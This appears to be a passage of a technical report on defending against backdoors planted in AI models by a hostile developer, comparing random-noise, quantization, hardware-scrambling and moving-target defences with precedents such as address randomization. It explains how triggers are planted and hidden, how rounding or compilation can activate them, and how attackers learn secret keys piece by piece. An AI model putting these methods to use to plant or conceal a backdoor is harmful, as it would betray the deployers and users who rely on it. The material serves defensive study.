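A deployer who notices the three copies can delete two of them and train the third. The proof also does not cover random noise, which changes the weights of all three copies at once, but redundancy gives some protection against noise too. If noise breaks the trigger in each copy 30 per cent of the time, independently, it breaks at least two of the three 21.6 per cent of the time. With eleven copies and a majority vote, the trigger fails 7.8 per cent of the time. By duplicating only the trigger's circuit, a developer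 could make the planted behaviour less fragile than the ordinary skill.

### A backdoor hidden under noise

In May 2026 Choudhary and colleagues published an attack, Sparse Backdoor, in which the developer adds the noise. The attack changes only the last layers of an image classifier. Let $w_j$ be the weights that feed the layer's output $j$. For a selection of outputs, the developer replaces them with

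$$\tilde w_j = w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j s.$$

Here $s$ is a secret direction, $\xi_j$ is a random strength and $\eta_j$ is ordinary Gaussian noise, which hides the rest of the change. The features of normal images are mostly orthogonal to $s$, so the extra term $\xi_j s$ has a limited effect on them. The trigger changes each colour value by at most 24 out of 255 and pushes the features along $s$. In the final layer, the developer gives the largest $\xi_j$ to the class it wants, so the trigger raises that class's score the most.

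The next table shows clean accuracy before and after the attack, the attack success rate, and the success rate after the deployer fine-tuned the altered layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and GTSRB contains images of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
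| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
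| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the losses in the detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The larger losses would be obvious in a comparison with the original model, but the deployer does not have that model. Fine-tuning removed the trigger almost completely in two cases and hardly at all in three. It restored accuracy much faster than it removed the trigger. The small network on CIFAR-10 had recovered to 79.1 per cent accuracy after one pass of fine-tuning, but its trigger still worked over 99 per cent of the time after twenty passes. A deployer who judged the fine-tuning by accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had removed the trigger.

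Choudhary and colleagues did not test noise added by the deployer, but their settings give some idea of how large it would have to be. The strengths $\xi_j$ were typically between 64 and 160 times as large as the noise in any one direction, so the extra term would hardly change if the deployer added as much noise as the developer had. That much noise would not harm the model much either, because the developer's noise alone left at least 97 per cent of a clean model's answers unchanged. Much larger noise might stop the trigger before it ruined the ordinary answers, depending on the margins, which the paper gives only for ordinary images.

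The developer faces a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and making it robust. The proof that no efficient test can find the backdoor concerns networks that grow without limit, and it restricts how large the backdoor's strength, $\xi_j$, can be relative to the noise. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the proof's formula allows a strength of only about four times the noise, ignoring constants, but the experiments used at least 96 times. A developer who stayed within the formula's limit would have a weaker trigger, which the deployer's noise would have a better chance of breaking.

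### Behaviours triggered by the hardware

Small random changes work far better against the classifiers that Möller and colleagues built in January 2026. How these classifiers label a chosen picture depends on how each graphics processor rounds numbers. In the bank's case, an investigator could rerun a suspicious loan application on an office computer and see it refused, even though the bank's server had approved it.

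The attack first moves the boundary between two classes until it almost touches the chosen picture. It then makes tiny changes to the model until rounding differences between two chips put the picture on opposite sides of the boundary. In tests on five types of Nvidia processor and three image networks, it succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time for every pair of devices except one, whose two processors computed exactly the same numbers for one of the networks. Half of the altered models kept at least 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The attack worked more than half the time for up to four chosen pictures in one model, but failed for larger sets.

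The researchers added random noise to the picture and measured it in units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between a number and the next one the computer can represent. The backdoor survived noise of up to about 1,000 units and faded quickly beyond that. For a colour value between 0.5 and 1 in the usual 32-bit format, 1,000 units is about 0.00006, or about 1/65 of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A deployer can therefore add many times more noise than this without visibly changing the picture, and ordinary accuracy should hardly suffer.

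Changing the batch size, the number of inputs that the chip processes together, was a less reliable defence. Batch size can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the researchers ran the chosen picture in batches of sizes that the attacker had not known. Depending on the network and the devices, the attack's success rate stayed near 100 per cent, dropped to about 50 or 20 per cent, or fell almost to zero. The deployer can choose the batch size at random, but in some set-ups this does not affect the relevant calculations.

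Lower numerical precision and brief fine-tuning gave these remaining success rates:

| Change by the deployer | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision (some calculations use fewer digits) | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

One step of fine-tuning was more effective against the hardware backdoor than 20 full passes were against some versions of Sparse Backdoor. The hardware backdoor works only if the decision boundary stays almost exactly where the developer put it, and nearly any change to the weights moves that boundary.

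These tests count a success when two devices disagree, so a low success rate does not guarantee a correct answer. The boundary still runs close to the chosen picture, and random noise may push the picture to either side. Both devices might then agree on the wrong class, perhaps as often as half the time. An accomplice who could resubmit the picture would soon get the wrong answer, although no longer only on the chosen chip. Fine-tuning deals with the cause more directly because it moves the boundary.

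The tests also used backdoors that were not designed to withstand these defences. A developer who expected noise in the picture could try to make the behaviour depend on a calculation inside the network that the picture does not affect. The deployer would then have to change the weights or the arithmetic.

### When a standard step is the trigger

A predictable change to a model can activate a planted behaviour instead of removing it. Deployers often quantize a large model before running it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. Möller and colleagues cite two papers, *Qu-anti-zation* (2021) and *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2023), on backdoors that appear only as a result of this rounding. A deployer who tested the model as delivered would see normal behaviour. They also cite *Your Compiler Is Backdooring Your Model* (2025),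 in which a compiler that has not been tampered with triggers the backdoor through its usual work of preparing the model to run on particular hardware.

Rounding can have this effect because the developer can predict its errors. Suppose a deployer rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and a unit in the network adds up 1,000 weights. If the weights are arbitrary, the errors mostly cancel and the total moves by about 0.9. If the developer has chosen every weight so that it rounds up by 0.04, the total moves by 40, which could be enough to switch on a dormant mechanism.

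The deployer can prevent this by rounding at random. A weight that lies six tenths of the way from one permitted value to the next goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. The expected error is then zero for every weight, whatever value the developer chose. In the example, the total typically moves by about 1.5 instead of 40. The developer can know the method and all the probabilities, but has to fix the weights before the deployer draws the random numbers. But random rounding makes the errors in ordinary weights about 1.4 times as large, and it has no effect on a trigger that already works before quantization.

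Fine-tuning could activate a behaviour in the same way if the developer could predict its result, for instance if many customers adapt the model with the same public dataset and settings. Private data and a random training order would make the result harder to predict. The deployer would still need to test the model again after the final change, because tests on the delivered weights would not reveal a behaviour that appears only after that change.

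## How secret randomization has fared in deployed systems

The experiments on models all took place in laboratories, but operating systems have kept random choices secret from attackers since 2000. Their developers are usually honest, and the attacker is an outsider exploiting an accidental bug. This record is therefore better evidence of how attackers learn a key than of how a hostile supplier would prepare for one. Chip designers, however, have proposed secret scrambling as a defence against their own suppliers.

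### Random positions in memory

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered positions in memory, called addresses. Some bugs let an attacker overwrite the address the program will jump to next. The attacker can then send the program to code it has already loaded, such as a library function that runs commands. To do this, the attacker needs the function's exact address, which used to be the same on every computer with the same software.

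Address-space layout randomization loads a program and its libraries at random addresses. The program runs as before because the loader fills in the new addresses, but the attacker has to guess them. The PaX project released the first version, for Linux, in 2000, according to *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011). By 2007, Windows and Mac OS X also had some form of it.

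The secret key is the random distance by which the system moves each area of memory, and the system can use only distances that leave the computer usable. On 32-bit computers, PaX could vary only 16 bits of a library's address, which gives 65,536 possible positions. The last 12 bits were fixed because memory comes in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and varying the top four would have left too little unbroken space for large files.

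Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, took minutes to find the position of a library that PaX had randomized. They attacked the Apache web server after adding a bug modelled on a real one. Apache handles requests in child processes that share one memory layout, so when a wrong guess crashed a child process, its replacement had the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attack took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, with a range of 29 to 810. One right guess was enough because PaX moved the whole library as a block, so the position of one function revealed the positions of all the others.

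### What drawing a new key adds

If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each position that fails. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so with $N$ positions the average number of guesses is

$$\frac{1+2+\cdots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2},$$

or about 32,768 when $N$ is 65,536. If the system draws a new layout after every guess, a failure rules nothing out. Each guess then succeeds with probability $1/N$, and the average rises to $N$, or 65,536. No schedule can do better than a new layout for every guess, so against guessing, re-drawing can at most double the attacker's work. One more random bit in the key would do the same. Over the first thousand guesses the schedule hardly matters, since the chance of success is 1.53 per cent with a fixed layout and 1.51 per cent with a new one each time.

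A larger key helps far more. The attack on Apache made about 150 guesses a second, assuming its ten trials took the expected number of guesses. At that speed, a 20-bit key would last about an hour on average and a 40-bit key about 115 years. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available. Linux has used 28 bits for the area that holds libraries. A key of that size would last about ten days on average, but the attack would cause more than a hundred million crashes, which somebody would probably notice.

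The attacker can also make one guess work for many keys. Padding the inserted code with 127 harmless one-byte instructions lets the program land on any of 128 positions, which can remove up to seven bits from the key. Attackers targeting web browsers have filled much of memory with copies of their code. Evans and colleagues report that a well-built attack of this kind often succeeds on the first attempt. An accomplice can use the same method on an image by covering it with copies of a patch, so that one lands in the right place whatever the shift.

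Re-drawing the layout often is more useful against leaks. PaX moves each area of memory as a block, so one leaked address can reveal the key for that area. A program can leak an address in an error message, or in a reply that runs past the end of its intended text. Software can turn the leaked address into an attack automatically, so the delay between leak and attack may be only two network round trips, which is too short for a daily change of layout to help.

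### A key learned piece by piece

Instruction-set randomization protects against attackers who insert their own code. The loader XORs each byte of the program's machine code with a secret key byte. Just before the processor executes an instruction, the system applies the same XOR again to recover the original. Inserted code was never XORed by the loader, so this step turns it into nonsense and the program usually crashes. The attacker has to guess the key, and a 32-bit key has 4.3 billion possible values.

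Sovarel, Evans and Paul (2005), in *Where's the FEEB?*, found that an attacker can guess the key one byte at a time. The attacker uses the guessed byte to encode a one-byte machine instruction, injects it, and watches how the server reacts. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, while a right one has a different visible effect. Apart from some false signals, each byte takes at most 256 attempts, so four bytes take at most 1,024 instead of 4.3 billion.

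Many bugs allow only a slower version of the attack, which starts with a two-byte instruction and can need 66,048 attempts. On a test server, this version found 100 bytes of a longer key in just over six minutes. Those 100 bytes were enough to run a worm of any length.

Sovarel and colleagues had to weaken the defence they tested, RISE, before their attack worked. RISE gives each child process its own key for any memory that the parent has not yet used, so what an attacker learns from crashing one process does not apply to the next. They removed this protection, switched off layout randomization, and wrote the vulnerable server themselves. The practical risk was greater for less resource-intensive designs that repeat one 32-bit key. A strong cipher such as AES would also have stopped the attacker's search for the key, but decrypting every instruction with it might be too slow.

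AprilPyone and Kiya exploited the same weakness in an image classifier. They could search for its bit-flipping key step by step because a nearly correct key gave nearly correct answers. The number of possible keys measures security only if the attacker cannot check part of a key separately. Evans and colleagues give the example of combining a 24-bit random layout with scrambled instructions that an attacker can learn one byte at a time. If the attacker sees no difference until both guesses are right, they must search $2^{24}\times 256$ combinations, or about 4.3 billion. If they can test each defence alone, they must search only $2^{24}+256$ possibilities, or about 16.8 million.

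### When changing the key helps

Evans and colleagues sort attacks into five types and examine how much changing its key helps a moving-target defence against each. The table adds the closest counterpart to each type for an AI model.

| Attack on a program | Counterpart for a model | Benefit of changing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Use something the key does not alter | A topic trigger when the deployer paraphrases | None |
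| Get the program itself to apply the key | A model that deciphers scrambled prompts | None |
| Guess, or cover many keys at once | A patch stamped in many places | At most doubles the time |
| Read the key from a leak | A reply that quotes the transformed prompt | Some, if the key changes very often |
| Learn the key piece by piece | A step-by-step search for an image key | Possibly large |

In the last case the benefit depends on how many attempts the attacker can make before the key changes. Suppose the key has four bytes and the attacker finds them in order, trying the 256 values of each in turn. For $m$ up to 256, the chance of finding all four within $m$ attempts is

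$$P(m)=\binom{m}{4}\Big/256^4 .$$

If the system changes the key after every $m$ attempts, the attacker has to start again each time.

| Key changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 514 |
| 100 attempts | 0.9% | about 110,000 |
| 25 attempts | 0.012% | about 8.5 million |
| 4 attempts | 0.000006% | about 17 billion |

Changing the key after every 100 attempts multiplies the work by more than 200, but at the speed of the Apache attack the search would still take only about twelve minutes. Evans and colleagues call that rate of key changes ineffective. They also cite a system that changed its XOR keys every 100 milliseconds, with an average overhead of 14 per cent. At the speed of the Apache attack, an attacker could make about 15 attempts between changes.

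An operator could change the key whenever a process crashes, since failed guesses cause crashes. But then anyone who can crash a process can keep the server busy restarting. Shacham and colleagues raise a similar objection to programs that watch for crashes. If the program reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and still succeed in about two and a half days on average. If it shuts the server down, the attacker can easily take the service offline. A model's deployer is worse off because a failed trigger gets an ordinary answer instead of causing a crash, so there may be nothing to notice.

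Evans and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no secret. An N-variant system runs two or more versions of a program on the same input and raises an alarm if they behave differently. If all the addresses in one version begin with 0 and all those in the other begin with 1, no absolute address is valid in both. Even an attacker who knows both layouts therefore cannot write one input that works on both versions.

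Asking a multiple-choice question twice could expose some planted behaviours. The deployer would reorder the options so that each has a different letter the second time. A planted rule to answer "B" would then select two different options, which the deployer could detect. The comparison would miss a rule that chooses an option by its content, because the same option would be selected both times. The method doubles the number of queries, and it would cause many false alarms if the model often chooses a different option when the order changes.

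Layout randomization remains standard despite these attacks, but few other moving-target defences are widely used. Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the placement of objects in memory varies on Linux, macOS and Windows. They call the technique crucial but find exploitable weaknesses in real implementations. Some weaknesses have come from incomplete coverage. For example, Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved the libraries but not the program's own code, so an attacker could use that code without guessing its address. Operating systems keep layout randomization as one obstacle among several, and a deployer of models could use a secret transform in the same way.

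### Untrusted parts of a chip

The closest precedent for a hostile model developer is a hostile chip designer. Companies build processors partly from circuits that other firms supply, and a supplier can add a circuit that misbehaves when a chosen value arrives. Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, proposed disabling such circuits without having to find them. Small trusted circuits change the data before it enters each untrusted component, so the component never receives the trigger intact.

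Their method depends on what the component does. Memory only has to return what it received, so a trusted circuit can XOR each value with a secret key on the way in and again on the way out. A component that calculates needs a transform that passes through the calculation in a known way. For a circuit that squares numbers, the designer can use

$$x^2=\frac{(kx)^2}{k^2}.$$

The untrusted circuit receives $kx$ instead of $x$, and a trusted circuit divides the result by $k^2$. If $k$ is a power of two, the trusted multiplication and division only shift binary digits, which takes very little hardware but allows few keys. Other values of $k$ allow more keys, but the trusted circuits may then become as complicated as the one they guard. No choice of $k$ changes a trigger value of zero, because zero multiplied by $k$ is still zero.

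A circuit can also misbehave after a set number of clock cycles or a particular sequence of events, rather than on a single value. Waksman and Sethumadhavan reset any cycle counter by briefly cutting the component's power before it has run for longer than it did in the buyer's tests. To disrupt sequences, they reorder events or insert dummy ones. They measured an average slowdown of less than 1 per cent on SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs.

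Scrambling makes long triggers unreliable but may set off short ones by accident. If a component receives a billion random-looking scrambled values a second, a particular 32-bit value arrives about every four seconds, and a particular 64-bit value about once in 585 years. Short triggers are a small problem in practice because ordinary tests with random values would set them off too. A supplier who wants to pass those tests has to choose a long trigger, which is the kind scrambling works best against.

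The protection covers deterministic, digital backdoors in the design, but not circuits that respond to temperature or voltage. The buyer also has to trust whoever makes the scrambling circuits. Where a calculation has no suitable relation, the buyer can get the same component from two suppliers and compare the results.

Scrambling works for arithmetic units because a designer can specify exactly how the answer to the scrambled question relates to the original answer, and because the unit handles all numbers equally well, including random-looking ones. No such relation, called a self-reduction, is known for natural language, and a language model has learned to handle only text that resembles its training data. Cutting the power resets a chip's internal count of time, but there is no equivalent defence against a date trigger in a model, which usually gets the date from its prompt.

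### Moving targets in malware detection

Machine-learning researchers have built moving-target defences for classifiers, mostly against outside attackers. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four of them. The malware detectors classify a program as harmless or malicious from a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker adds or removes features until the detector classifies a malicious program as harmless. The defender trains every model, so none contains a planted behaviour.

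The four defences change different things:

- DeepMTD makes copies of one network with altered weights, flags an input if the copies disagree too much, and replaces the copies when the system is idle.
- Morphence also makes altered copies, trains some of them against attacks, and returns the answer of the most confident one. It replaces them after a set number of queries.
- MTDeep uses game theory to decide how often to use each of several models.
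- StratDef picks among models of different kinds, such as neural networks and decision trees, at the time of each query.

The attackers did not know that they faced a moving target. In the stand-in attack, they asked the detector to label up to about 1,500 programs, trained stand-in models on the answers, and looked for altered malware that fooled the stand-ins. In the query attack, they changed one feature at a time and queried the detector after each change. Some attackers also had the detector's training data. The table gives the share of attempts that evaded detection. For the stand-in attack, it counts only malware that had already fooled the stand-ins. The averages for the query attack include a few static defences that the researchers tested for comparison.

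| Collection of programs | Stand-ins, average | Stand-ins, best result | Queries, average | Queries with training data, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 84.6% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The results for stand-ins are lower on Windows partly because attackers there could add features but not remove them. Against attackers without the training data, most defences failed within 100 queries on the Android collections and 150 on the Windows one.

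Two of the four defences changed little in practice. DeepMTD replaced its copies only when it had no work to do, and MTDeep's calculation always chose a single model. StratDef did best overall. The stand-in attack evaded it less than 1 per cent of the time on AndroZoo. Malware that had evaded StratDef once did not always do so again, and on the Windows collection it succeeded in only about half of repeated attempts. Malware that had evaded any of the other three defences once evaded it every time. However, attackers who combined queries with the training data often evaded StratDef too.

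Rashid and Such conclude that the models have to differ in kind. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from theory. It argues that rotating among the models in a Rashomon set, a collection of models that perform almost equally well on a task, stops an attack only if some of them answer the attacked inputs differently.

Hiding a model's weights gives limited protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a defender who retrains a published model with different random numbers and keeps the new weights secret. Attacks built on one other copy worked less well but remained effective. When the attacker trained several copies and looked for a file that fooled all of them, the attack was nearly as effective as one made with the hidden weights.

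This weakens the case for rotating among altered versions of a delivered model. Independently retrained models shared enough weaknesses for the attack to carry over, and altered versions of one model also share its planted behaviour. Models from different suppliers would be a better pool, because a trigger planted by one developer should not work on the others' models unless the models share a base model or training data. But the deployer then has to pay for several models, and an accomplice still succeeds whenever the compromised model answers.

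### What repeated queries reveal

A series of queries can reveal when a key changes as well as what it is. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same program up to 10,000 times. The label changed between 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so they inferred that Morphence replaced its models about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who needs 100 queries can then finish well before the next change. Rashid and Such advise defenders to change models at random or based on time, because users control how many queries they send. They also advise defenders to assume that attackers will discover the schedule.

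An attacker learns the key faster when each answer rules out more keys. Trying 65,536 keys one by one is slow because each failure rules out only one, but 16 queries would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the remaining keys. The shifted-image defence, with 64 possible positions, allows this halving search. An accomplice can stamp patches on half of the positions and see whether the trigger fires. If the extra patches do not disturb the detector, six such queries identify a fixed shift, compared with about 32 on average when trying one position at a time.

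Drawing a new random shift for each query prevents this search, because each answer concerns a shift that will recur only by chance. By sending one input many times, the accomplice can learn only the probability of each answer. The accomplice can still compare these probabilities across candidate triggers to find the one that works most often, but by Kerckhoffs's principle the deployer should assume that attackers already know them.

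Recent work on power grids tries to measure this learning directly. Grid operators use classifiers to detect false sensor readings, and *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes a pool of classifiers that the operator replaces periodically. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) describes a test in which the operator varies settings of the grid itself, while an attacker trains on a growing number of past measurements and builds 100 attacks at each stage. A model deployer could run the same kind of test and plot attack success against the number of answers the attacker has seen. The point where success begins to rise would show how soon the key has to change.

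A deployer can slow the attacker by returning a decision instead of a score and by limiting each customer's queries. Query limits work poorly against an attacker with many accounts. Shacham and colleagues note that someone who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers can make each guess from a different one.

### What it costs to run

Randomization adds anywhere from one random draw, for moving an image or shuffling options, to the 100,000 model runs used for a smoothing certificate. Methods that train something for each key, such as REFINE, need extra computation during set-up instead.

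Accuracy also falls, and the average loss can hide a rise in false alarms. Rashid and Such found that Morphence resisted some attacks well but flagged more harmless programs as malicious, as did a system that raised the alarm whenever any one of its models did. Each false alarm takes up a security analyst's time, and the equivalent error at a bank is refusing a loan to a good customer.

Fresh randomness also causes a problem even without an attacker. If a borderline loan application has a 10 per cent chance of approval on each draw, an applicant who submits it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval. The bank could derive the draw from a secret key and the contents of the application, so that identical applications always get the same answer. But this reintroduces a long-lived key, and an applicant could still get a new draw by changing one digit on the form.

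Shacham and colleagues found that randomized programs are harder to debug and support, since a failure may occur under one layout and not another. Similarly, if a bank uses a randomized model and has to explain a refused loan, it must be able to rerun the model exactly as it ran that day. It therefore has to store the key or the random draw with each decision, and protect that record for as long as the key stays in use.

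Safety testing is a larger burden, because every key produces a slightly different system. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one ordinary query in 1,000 gets a harmful answer, a deployer needs to run about 3,000 test queries and get no harmful answers. With a fixed key, it can test the system once. If it changes the key every week and tests each one, it needs about 156,000 test queries a year.

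When a system draws a new key for each query, 3,000 queries are enough to test the average harmful-answer rate over all keys. If that average is below one in 1,000, at most 1 per cent of keys can have a rate above 10 per cent. With a new key for each query, a bad key affects only one answer, whereas a deployer who changed keys weekly and relied on the same average might run a bad key for a week. None of these tests measures the response to a trigger that the deployer doesn't know.

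The key also has to stay secret. Suppose 20 employees can read it and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent over one year and 45 per cent over three. It is easy to underestimate how many people have access, because anyone who can see a query both before and after the transform may be able to work out the key. That can include the people who maintain the logs, and the developer's support engineers if the deployer sends them transformed inputs with a fault report. Layout randomization has the same problem. Fixing a finer layout when compiling a library adds 10 to 12 bits to the key, but any user of the computer can look up that layout.

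The model should not have access to the key either. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker extracted every secret from the prompts of three leading models, while a filter in ordinary code outside the model let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Random markers around a user's text have to appear in the prompt, so the system needs to generate new ones for every request.

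| Cost | Fixed key | Key changed on a schedule | Fresh randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Once | Again for each key | None for simple transforms, too slow if each key needs training |
| Average guesses with 65,536 keys | 32,768 | Between the two | 65,536 |
| Effect of a leaked key | Lasts until someone notices | Lasts until the next change | Limited to one query |
| Safety testing | One exact system | Each key, or a sample of keys | A sample of draws |
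| Rerunning an old decision | Keep one key | Keep every past key | Record every draw |
| What staff must protect | The key | The current key and the schedule | The random number generator |

Fresh randomness is the best choice for transforms that take little computation, provided the generator is unpredictable. An attacker who learns the internal state of a weak generator can calculate every later draw, which is as bad as learning a fixed key. For transforms that need training, the deployer can either change the transform on a schedule or pick one at random from a pool for each query. A pool of twenty REFINE input networks would take about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. If one of the twenty keys leaked, a trigger built only for that key would work on about one query in twenty until the deployer replaced the key.
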